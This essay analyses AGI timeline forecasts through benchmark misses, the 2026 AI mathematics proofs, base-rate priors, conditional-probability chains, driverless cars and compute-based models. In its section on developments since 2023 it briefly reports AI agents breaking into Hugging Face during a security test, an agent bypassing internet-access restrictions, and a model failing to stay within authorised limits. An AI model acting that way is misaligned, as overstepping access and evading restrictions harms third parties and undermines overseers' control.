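Todd's own forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical panelist was even further off.

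The FrontierMath scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI, which runs it, published a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of the problems, according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The 94% in September is presumably a score on the corrected problems, whereas forecasters in 2025 were predicting scores on the old ones. Some of the jump in 2026 may therefore come from the corrections. But AI had passed Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 a year early, before any problems were corrected. On the 43 corrected problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, which Epoch AI scores separately, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

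An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Experts and superforecasters both expected it to slightly more than double by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, which doubled the longest horizon. Todd had predicted about six hours by the end of the year, and he considers that forecast on track.

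Todd gives two reasons for his misses. First, AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 he didn't know whether that would last, so he guessed a rate between the old one and the new one. The faster rate continued. Second, he misjudged how scores rise. A score that doubles at regular intervals takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so someone who sees only the two-point gain will expect far too little progress later. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

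However, his claim that almost everyone was too slow is slightly too strong. The survey that Epoch AI scored was nearly exact on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* summarises those forecasts as about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Benchmarks could therefore be forecast well in 2025, and a panel that gives a late date for AGI forecast them less accurately than some others did.

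### The mathematics results of 2026

Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. The mathematician Alain Connes said at the time that they "are totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*.

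Expectations were still low a quarter of a century later. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing problem of this rank in about 2054, according to Todd. In the previous round, in 2023, the median was 27 years, or about 2050, as VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* puts the median expert's chance at 10% for 2027 and 60% by 2040, even counting cases in which AI only provided substantial help. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. But in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such a result, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

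On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published what it described as a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. OpenAI's proof gives a case where it doesn't. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Says Internal AI System Solved Longstanding Navier-Stokes Problem* (2026), a vortex spirals inward and stretches until its speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its total energy stays finite. A smooth outside force drives the fluid. Two of the four official versions of the problem allow such a force, and OpenAI says it proved those two. Whether a fluid can do the same with no outside force is a separate question.

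OpenAI's researchers set an unreleased model to work on all six unsolved Millennium problems on 1 September, and were surprised by the result. "We didn't expect it to solve any", one of them, Noam Brown, said in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). As many as 10,000 agents worked at once for about 88 hours, and the computing cost millions of dollars.

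There is a dispute over how much of the proof from OpenAI's system came from people's work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before the pair released it, but that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models.

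OpenAI published its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians asked about, as IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains. On the day of the announcement, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved. By 20 November, mathematicians thought the proof looked correct but had not fully vetted it, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In early December, researchers still had less confidence in OpenAI's proof than in the later Riemann proof, according to a BBC report cited in Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*.

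That later proof came from Alpöge, who worked with an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude. The Riemann hypothesis states that the zeta function, which encodes how prime numbers are distributed, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is ½. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he steered the work towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

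This result has much stronger outside support. A day later, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the statement and the proof. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Several independent programs then checked the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a more general version, which many other results depend on.

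The Clay Institute has not awarded a prize for either proof. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, and OpenAI says it won't claim the money, so the lack of a prize is weak evidence about whether the proofs are right. Neither result has yet met the conditions to resolve Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), which requires an AI that operates independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters.

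The Riemann proof alone makes the researchers' 2054 date for mathematics look badly wrong. But that date was strange even before the proof, because the same survey gave a 50% chance by 2042 of HLMI, which includes mathematics. In 2023, too, the date for a Millennium-class problem was later than the date for HLMI. Respondents apparently judged each question by itself, much as they did with tasks and occupations. Their date for mathematics probably had little effect on their date for AGI, so the 28-year miss is weaker evidence against 2042 than its size suggests.

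### Forecasts that were too fast

Company leaders have tended to predict too much too soon. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to eighteen. In October 2026 Hassabis predicted human-level AI in two to three years. Multiplying that by the same factor of one to three gives a range of 2028 to 2035, which still falls short of the 2040s. However, a correction based on forecasts a few months ahead may be far too small for a harder and more distant goal.

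*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, describes superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. Todd cites a grading in which real progress ran at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo's team had earlier graded progress in 2025 at about 65%. The scenario reaches superintelligence about 32 months after publication. At 65–90% of that pace, it would take 36 to 49 months, which would be between spring 2028 and spring 2029.

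That arithmetic supports the scenario less than it seems to, because the gradings cover only the period before AI takes over AI research in 2027, when most of the scenario's acceleration comes. Someone who expects AGI in the 2040s can accept everything graded so far and still think the acceleration won't come. Some of the scenario's forecasts were also too low. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

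In 2021, Kokotajlo also predicted how AI would develop up to 2026. Williams, who is sceptical about how fast AI will progress from here, says the forecast has held up surprisingly well.

Forecasters who expected little change in the wider economy were right. Most of them predicted no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Todd wrote at the time that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while". Those forecasts are weak evidence on whether AGI will come early or late, since Todd made the same prediction while giving AGI by 2030 a significant chance.

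### From benchmarks to a date for AGI

In August 2025 Todd expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030. It reached 94% about thirteen months later, roughly four times as fast as he had forecast. People who underestimate progress on benchmarks don't necessarily underestimate progress toward AGI. But if the expert panel's date for AGI were wrong by the same factor, the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 would shrink to six, and AGI would arrive around 2032.

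This argument has some merit because the panel's members made both kinds of forecast. Whatever made them underestimate progress on benchmarks, such as too little trust in recent trends, may also make their AGI date too late. Difficult original mathematics was also one of the clearer examples of what AI could not do. Globes reports that Martin Bridson, the president of the Clay Institute, now thinks nobody should underrate AI's raw intellectual ability relative to people's. He expects that discoveries scientists thought were decades away may come much sooner.

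But a factor taken from FrontierMath applies to AGI only if the two are similar targets. Mathematics is well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can mark a FrontierMath answer and Lean can check a proof. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI covers nearly all the work of every desk profession, and much of that work can't be checked automatically. The forecasters' errors also seem to shrink as the measure gets closer to ordinary working life. They were very large for FrontierMath and programming contests, moderate for the share of work done with AI, and close to zero for GDP and employment. This could mean that the economy is slow to adopt what AI can already do, or that AI is still much less useful at most jobs than one would expect from its test scores.

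Even within mathematics, it is unclear how broad the new ability is. Mathematicians develop concepts as well as proofs, and many had assumed that proving the Riemann hypothesis would need new theory. Nobody yet knows whether Claude's proof contains any. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped check the result, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that mathematicians can be sure it is right but don't yet understand how the argument works. When researchers examined an OpenAI proof of a related, weaker result from October, they found many familiar ideas in new combinations. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating's first impression is that the Riemann proof uses "completely different ingredients".

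Computers became better at chess than every human player without becoming much better at anything else, so forecasters learned little from this about when machines would do office work. But the systems behind the mathematical proofs of 2026 grew out of general-purpose language models that also write software and answer questions about law. Their success is therefore better evidence of general progress than a chess computer's was, though it doesn't show that the same models can run a long project with vague goals.

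The 2022 tournament offers a more direct test of whether short-run accuracy carries over to the long run, because its participants also estimated the chance of human extinction and other catastrophes by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between those estimates and accuracy on the questions that now have answers. Estimates of risk are different from dates for AGI, so this is only indirect evidence, but it counts against dismissing people's long-range forecasts because of their short-range mistakes.

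How far a forecaster should move a date in the 2040s depends on why they chose it. Someone who chose it because they thought AI could not produce original mathematics for decades no longer has that reason and should give an earlier date. Someone who mainly worried about unreliable work over many months, or about learning on the job, has less reason to change the date. Erdil's revision from about 2045 to 2040 looks reasonable on this evidence, though it would be hard to show that 2035 was wrong.

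The forecasters face a harder test in 2030, when more of the tournament's questions resolve, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%. If he does say so, both groups will have badly underestimated progress toward AGI as well as progress on benchmarks. A no from Bostrom would fit a forecast of AGI in 2033 nearly as well as one of AGI in 2045.

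## Base rates, chains of conditions and the example of driverless cars

Some arguments about the date of AGI make little use of recent progress in AI. A forecaster can ask how long ambitious research usually takes, or how many separate things must go right before AGI transforms the economy. A forecaster can also look at an earlier AI technology that seemed nearly finished, such as the driverless car. Forecasts made this way are largely unaffected by impressive product launches, but also by real progress.

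### How often ambitious research succeeds

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year AI research began as a field. Each year this person learns only how much effort went into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asked what chance this person should give AGI in the coming years. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost, so the definition doesn't involve robots.

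He started from a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has failed to happen in *n* trials, the rule gives it a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) in the next one. In 1956, before any failures, this would have meant a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research hardly ever succeeds that quickly, so Davidson chose a much smaller chance for the first year. Call it 1/*N*. After *n* years of failure, the chance for the next year is 1/(*N* + *n*). (He also considered versions in which failures lower the chance faster or more slowly, but he mostly used this one.)

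Davidson's best guess for the first year was 1 in 300. Counting 2026, researchers have failed for 70 years, so the chance for 2027 is 1/370. If that year fails too, the chance for 2028 is 1/371, and so on. The chance that every year from 2027 to 2045 fails is

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 387/388 = 369/388,

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. That is about 95%, which leaves a 5% chance of AGI by the end of 2045. Other first-year chances give very different answers:

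| Chance in the first year | Chance in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 1.4% | 21% |
| 1 in 50 | 0.8% | 14% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.6% | 10% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.3% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

A first-year chance of 1 in 300 amounts to an even chance of success within about 300 years. Davidson based this figure on several comparisons. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he lowered his estimate to a 25% chance of success in a century of work, which corresponds to 1 in 300. He thought the figure should be below 1 in 130 because technologies that transform work and society are so rare. Famous mathematical conjectures have had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. He considers all these comparisons fairly weak.

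Seventy years of research without success are weak evidence that AGI is far off, although people often cite them to argue that it must be. They lower the estimated yearly chance of success only from 1/300 to 1/370, because someone who expected the work to take centuries would also have expected the first seventy years to fail.

Calendar years may be the wrong unit to count, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore tried treating each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as one trial. He had set his first-year chance with ordinary research in mind. The US research workforce grew by about 4.3% a year, or roughly four trials a year, while AI research was growing by about 11% a year, or more than ten trials. Counting trials this way raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. The same calculation for 2045, with the failures up to 2026 included,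 gives about 9%.

The estimated chance of AGI by 2036 rises again, to 15%, if each 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI model counts as one trial. It is higher because chips were getting cheaper and companies were spending more on each model.

Davidson combined the three ways of counting and set aside 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. His estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs that he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), his estimate reaches 10% in about 2044 and 11% in 2050.

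Base rates therefore give a forecaster about as much reason to doubt 2045 as to doubt 2030. Anyone whose median is in the 2040s puts the chance of AGI by that date at 50%, while Davidson's method gives about 10%, so they must be relying on evidence of how far AI has come. It would be inconsistent for them to use base rates to dismiss the same evidence when it supports an earlier date.

Davidson meant his figures as a starting point, to be combined with whatever else a person knows. His method treats another year without AGI the same way in 2026 as in the 1970s, however much AI has improved in between. He also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. The estimate now needs that correction, but it also needs one for the abilities AI has gained since 2021, which the method has no way of making.

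When Epoch AI's explanation appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a commenter objected that nobody can say what the "first trial" of AGI was, let alone give it a sensible probability. The objection has some merit, because a project using 1957 computers had practically no chance of success, yet the formula makes 1957 the most likely year for AGI to arrive.

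Davidson dealt with this by modelling AGI as several separate goals that researchers must all reach. The yearly chance of success then starts near zero, rises for some decades and slowly falls. When he kept the chance of success within the first hundred years the same, the chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two goals and to 6.9% with a hundred. It rises because success becomes less likely in the earliest years, so it has to become more likely later to keep the hundred-year total the same. The model makes no assumption about how many of the goals researchers have already reached. Anyone who argues for a late date from the number of requirements has to show that several of them are still unmet.

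### Ten things that have to go right

Two entrants in a 2023 Open Philanthropy essay contest tried to do this. Ari Allyn-Feuer manages AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders is an engineer at OpenAI. The judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between 10% and 45%. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) put it at 0.4%.

They set a demanding standard for "transformative AGI". It had to do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and be running on a large scale by 2043. A machine as intelligent as people would not count if it were too expensive to replace them. They thought such a machine, or a cheap one with uneven abilities, might well exist by 2043.

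They broke the forecast into ten conditions. Each probability assumes that the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| Someone finds a way for AGI to learn faster than humans do | 40% | No longer an obstacle |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 75% |
| Someone invents cheap, good robots and produces them in quantity | 60% | 90% |
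| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 99% |
| Human regulation does not derail it | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 98% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

The 60% for algorithms reflects rapid progress and some persistent failures. For example, researchers had spent over a decade trying to simulate a worm with 302 neurons, and the simulated worm still couldn't crawl or eat. The 40% for learning reflects the years of trial and error people need to learn many skills. An AI that had to learn at the same speed could not master every occupation by 2043.

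Cost has the lowest probability, at 16%, and that figure depends heavily on how much computing the human brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second. They think computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than this would require, and would improve at most a hundredfold in 15 years. But Davidson uses his colleague Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15, which is 100,000 to a million times lower. If Carlsmith is right, most or all of the gap disappears, and the 16% would be much too low even though Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for a wide error in both directions.

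Their other figures keep the total low even for someone far more optimistic about software and cost. Each row of this table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change to the estimates | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Raise algorithms to 90%, learning to 90% and cost to 80% | 7% |
| Leave out robots | 11% |
| Raise chips and electricity to 90% | 22% |
| Halve each of the five risks of derailment | 37% |

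Leaving out robots is reasonable for anyone who defines AGI by desk work, as the Forecasting Research Institute does. Combined with the higher figures for software and cost, this change raises the chance to 11%, which is already within the judges' original range.

### Whether long products mislead

Multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a small number. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit this and discuss a well-known failure of the method. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance at each, and estimated his overall chance at about 2%. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than expected, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%.

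A chain can also be misleading when there are other ways to reach the goal. If someone could build transformative AGI without one of the ten conditions, that condition doesn't belong in the product. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they described each step generally enough to cover any likely route, assuming only that AGI will run on ordinary computer chips. They also say they adjusted for dependence between the steps. In a world close to AGI, they expect faster construction of chip factories and power plants than today, but also more regulation and a higher risk of war. They add that the same ten conditions give 41% by 2100, so the method can produce high numbers.

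Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's reply about alternative routes is fairly good, but their treatment of dependence has a gap. Their five risks of derailment together leave only a 38% chance that nothing derails AGI by 2043, so the total could not exceed 38% even if every technical problem were certain to be solved in time. They chose these figures on the assumption that AGI would come near the end of the twenty years. They tell readers who expect it within five or ten years to lower the risks substantially, because there would be less time for a war or a pandemic to intervene. Someone who becomes more optimistic about algorithms should therefore also lower their estimate of the risk from war, which is easy to miss when changing one figure at a time.

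They also assumed that early AGI would not greatly speed up the remaining steps, which many people who expect AGI soon would dispute.

Even taken at face value, their figures imply that transformative AGI is more likely than not to arrive after 2100, well past the 2040s. The conditions behind the figures are more useful, as a list of what could delay AGI. A forecaster who expects it in 2045 can use the list to identify which conditions they think will take that long to meet.

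### What has changed since 2023

The conditions about software look more likely to be met than they did. AI has produced original mathematics, and reinforcement learning partly makes up for slow learning because a model can make thousands of attempts at once. This method works much less well for teaching a class or managing a company, where the results of a decision may take months to appear.

The computing for OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem cost millions of dollars. If the bill was $5 million, each of the 10,000 agents cost around $6 an hour over the 88 hours, or somewhat more if fewer were running for part of the time. An agent's hour may be worth more or less than a mathematician's, so this doesn't settle whether AI can do a person's work for $25 an hour, but it suggests that 16% was too low for some kinds of intellectual work.

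Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 60% chance that no war, pandemic or depression would derail AGI over about twenty years. Part of that period has passed without a derailment. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of avoiding one in the remaining sixteen years is 66%.

Deliberate delay has become a more serious possibility. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI announced a broader pause in work with its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training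 of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

The heads of two leading companies have also called for slower progress. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. But President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press article *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

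In 2026 the companies stopped because their own systems had behaved dangerously. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had imagined somewhat different causes of delay. They expected governments to act once people feared for their jobs, and they thought a very intelligent AI might advise people to slow down.

The pauses of known length lasted weeks, while the forecasts of 2032 and 2042 are ten years apart. A single company can't delay AGI that long by stopping, since its competitors would carry on. It would probably take binding agreements between governments, including those of the US and China, and the US government has so far preferred voluntary ones. A worse accident could change this quickly. The events of 2026 are a reason to put more probability on late dates, but a weak reason to move a median by a decade.

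### Driverless cars

Self-driving seemed nearly solved for many years before it worked well enough to sell. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected 31 predictions, made between 1940 and 2023, of when self-driving cars would arrive. They graded 27 as too optimistic and left the other four open. In 1956 General Motors expected such cars by 1976. Herbert Simon predicted 1985. In 2015 and 2016 the heads of Ford, BMW and Lyft gave dates of 2020 or 2021, and from 2015 onwards the head of Tesla repeatedly said self-driving cars were at most two years away.

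Two of the predictions they left open look better. In 2010 the US Secretary of Transportation said 2025, and in 2014 Jaguar Land Rover said 2024. By May 2024 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was giving 50,000 paid rides a week in cars without drivers. That was far from widespread use, but predictions that had allowed ten or fifteen years were much closer than those that had allowed three.

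Waymo has grown quickly since then. By March 2026 it was giving 500,000 paid rides a week in ten US cities with about 3,000 cars, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas after launches in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on 1 September. The fleet had reached roughly 4,000 cars by October, and the company reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*.

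Driverless taxis are still a tiny part of the market. Uber completed about 13.5 billion trips in 2025, or 260 million a week, so Waymo's rides in March were about 0.2% of that. Waymo's cars sometimes get stuck and need help from police or firefighters, and US safety agencies have investigated how they behave around school buses. In California, Waymo gave a record 1,528,823 rides in September 2026, but its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, according to state data analyzed in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

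Sceptics were also wrong about driverless cars. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders pointed out that Uber and Lyft had given up on developing them and that investors were losing confidence. They thought it was not obvious that AI drivers would match people in cost and quality even by 2043. Waymo's weekly rides then grew tenfold between May 2024 and March 2026, doubling about every seven months, so someone who judged the technology by its slow years would have badly underestimated its growth.

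### Reliability and software

Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI team for Tesla's self-driving software, gave Patel an explanation for the long wait in the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one "nine" of reliability. Each further nine (99%, then 99.9%, then 99.99%) takes about as much work as the first. Each removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures, and those left are rarer and stranger. Karpathy said his team got through two or three nines in about five years at Tesla.

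Reliability affects the date of AGI because long jobs need very reliable steps. Suppose a project has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. At 99% reliability per step, the project succeeds 37% of the time. At 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time, and at 99.99% it succeeds 99% of the time. If each additional nine of reliability takes two years, an AI that is now 90% reliable per step would need about six years to reach 99.99%. If each takes five years, it would need fifteen. Someone could therefore accept that today's AI agents are impressive and still expect AGI in the 2040s.

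But most mistakes in software don't ruin the project. A programmer can run the code, see it fail and try again, whereas a driverless car on a motorway has to get it right the first time. An AI that notices and corrects its own errors can complete 100 steps without being 99.99% reliable at each one. Practice also takes much less time and money. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explain that a chess program could play 44 million games against itself in nine hours, while driving companies spent years and billions of dollars collecting experience on real roads. Software is closer to chess in this respect, at least when a test can show whether the program works.

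Karpathy thinks the comparison with driving still holds for important software, because a single mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. OpenAI's recent experience supports him, since occasional bad behaviour delayed a very capable system, much as it delayed driverless cars. The company shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

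The comparison therefore gives little reason to expect slow progress on code that people can easily test and discard if it fails. It gives more reason to expect delays before anyone lets AI run a bank's computers or manage a long project without supervision. How much these delays affect a forecast depends on the definition of AGI. Erdil's milestone includes every remote job, so his date depends on the jobs that tolerate the fewest errors. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, an AI can fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation and still qualify.

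### Robots

Some definitions of AGI require a machine that can do physical work as well as desk work. Waymo's cars are robots of a kind, but they only have to steer, accelerate and brake, and avoid touching anything. A robot that cooks or repairs plumbing has to handle thousands of different objects, many of them soft, slippery or fragile.

In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought even walking was an unsolved problem for robots. Ants, with about 250,000 neurons, walk over rough ground soon after they hatch. The most agile robots, from Boston Dynamics, relied on rules engineers had written by hand, while a robot that had learned to walk using a neural network often tripped on a flat floor. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders still put the chance of cheap, capable robots by 2043 at 60%, assuming AGI would help design them.

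Robots had improved a good deal by the end of 2025, but they still did narrow jobs or needed help. Figure reported in November 2025 that its human-shaped robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory, which is useful work but a single repeated task. Physical Intelligence had shown robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms that were new to them, though they often made mistakes. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot called Neo, with first deliveries planned for 2026. When Neo can't do a chore on its own, an employee can control it remotely.

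Home robots thus seem to be about where driverless cars were in the mid-2010s, when the demonstrations were good but people still had to step in. If they took as long as cars did to get from there to a commercial service in a dozen cities, they would be doing ordinary housework without supervision in the second half of the 2030s. They might take longer, since a home is less orderly than a road and housework involves many more kinds of task. They might be quicker, because engineers can now build on general-purpose AI models that didn't exist in 2015, and a robot that drops a plate does less harm than a car that hits a pedestrian.

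Someone whose definition of AGI includes physical work can therefore reasonably forecast AGI in the 2040s even if they expect AI to handle most desk work by the early 2030s. Metaculus forecasters give a median date of 2033 on a question that includes a robot, but that robot only has to assemble a model car.

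## Models based on computing power

An AI system's computing power is much easier to measure than its intelligence, and it has grown along fairly steady trends for decades. Several forecasters have tried to use those trends to predict when AGI will arrive. They estimate how much computing power AGI needs, project how much a developer could afford in each future year, and look for the first year in which a developer could afford enough.

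The method assumes that computing power is the main limit on AI progress. Many of the techniques behind modern AI are decades old and only began to outperform alternatives once researchers had faster computers, as Epoch AI notes in a guide to the best known of these forecasts. But if AGI also needs an idea that nobody has had yet, the calculation only estimates when enough computing power becomes affordable, and AGI could come much later.

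### Biological anchors

In a 2020 draft report of more than 200 pages, Ajeya Cotra forecast when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model. She called a model transformative if running many copies of it at once would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Cotra first estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AGI with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody had trained one, so she took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing a brain. The answer depends on whether a brain's training consists of one childhood or the whole of evolution. She used several answers, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight.

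| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network as powerful as a brain, learning from tasks of seconds to minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network as powerful as a brain, with one adjustable number per byte of the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same as the short horizon, but with tasks of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
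| Neural network, long horizon | The same, but with tasks of days to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None | All the anchors are much too low | – | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 of our ancestors were alive at any time and that each computed, on average, about as much as a nematode worm. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because things people build are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature. The lifetime anchor would also have meant that a model the size of AlphaStar, which played the computer game *StarCraft II*, had a substantial chance of transforming the world.

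The three neural network anchors have most of the weight. Each multiplies three quantities:

training FLOP = (FLOP per second of experience) × (number of examples) × (seconds of experience per example)

The first quantity is based on the brain. The second comes from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a network's size, its training data and its performance. The third is the "horizon", the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. This is about a second for a model that predicts the next word, but might be a year for one that runs a company. Cotra's horizons range from one second to about thirty years, and she considered them the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

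She then projected how much computation a developer could afford. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Forecasters call the combined effect of more computation and better algorithms "effective compute". Under her assumptions, it would grow about 2.5-fold a year after 2025, and more slowly once the limits took effect.

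Her model gave transformative AI an 8% chance before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040, mainly because she came to think that a transformative model need only do most of the work of AI research, since it would then speed up the development of everything else. She had previously assumed that it must do nearly everything a remote worker can do. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. In March 2026 she put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of that year at around 10%, and thought it much more likely in the following three to five years.

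### How fast algorithms improve

Cotra's largest error was about algorithmic progress, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten. She had warned readers that she spent the least time on that part. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown of AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. By 2019, researchers could match AlexNet with 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers can't directly optimise for a result that nobody has achieved.

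Later research found that the measured speed of improvement varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Researchers had already made most of the easy improvements for a task like AlexNet's, but the most advanced models could still improve a lot.

| Estimate | Measured on | Gain per year | Years for a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption, 2020 | Nothing directly | 1.3-fold | 26 |
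| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image recognition | 1.7-fold | 13 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Image recognition | 2.5-fold | 7.5 |
| Epoch AI's figure in the retrospective | The most advanced models | 3-fold | 6 |

These estimates are rough. Epoch AI gives the third one an 80% range that runs from about 1.8-fold to 6-fold a year.

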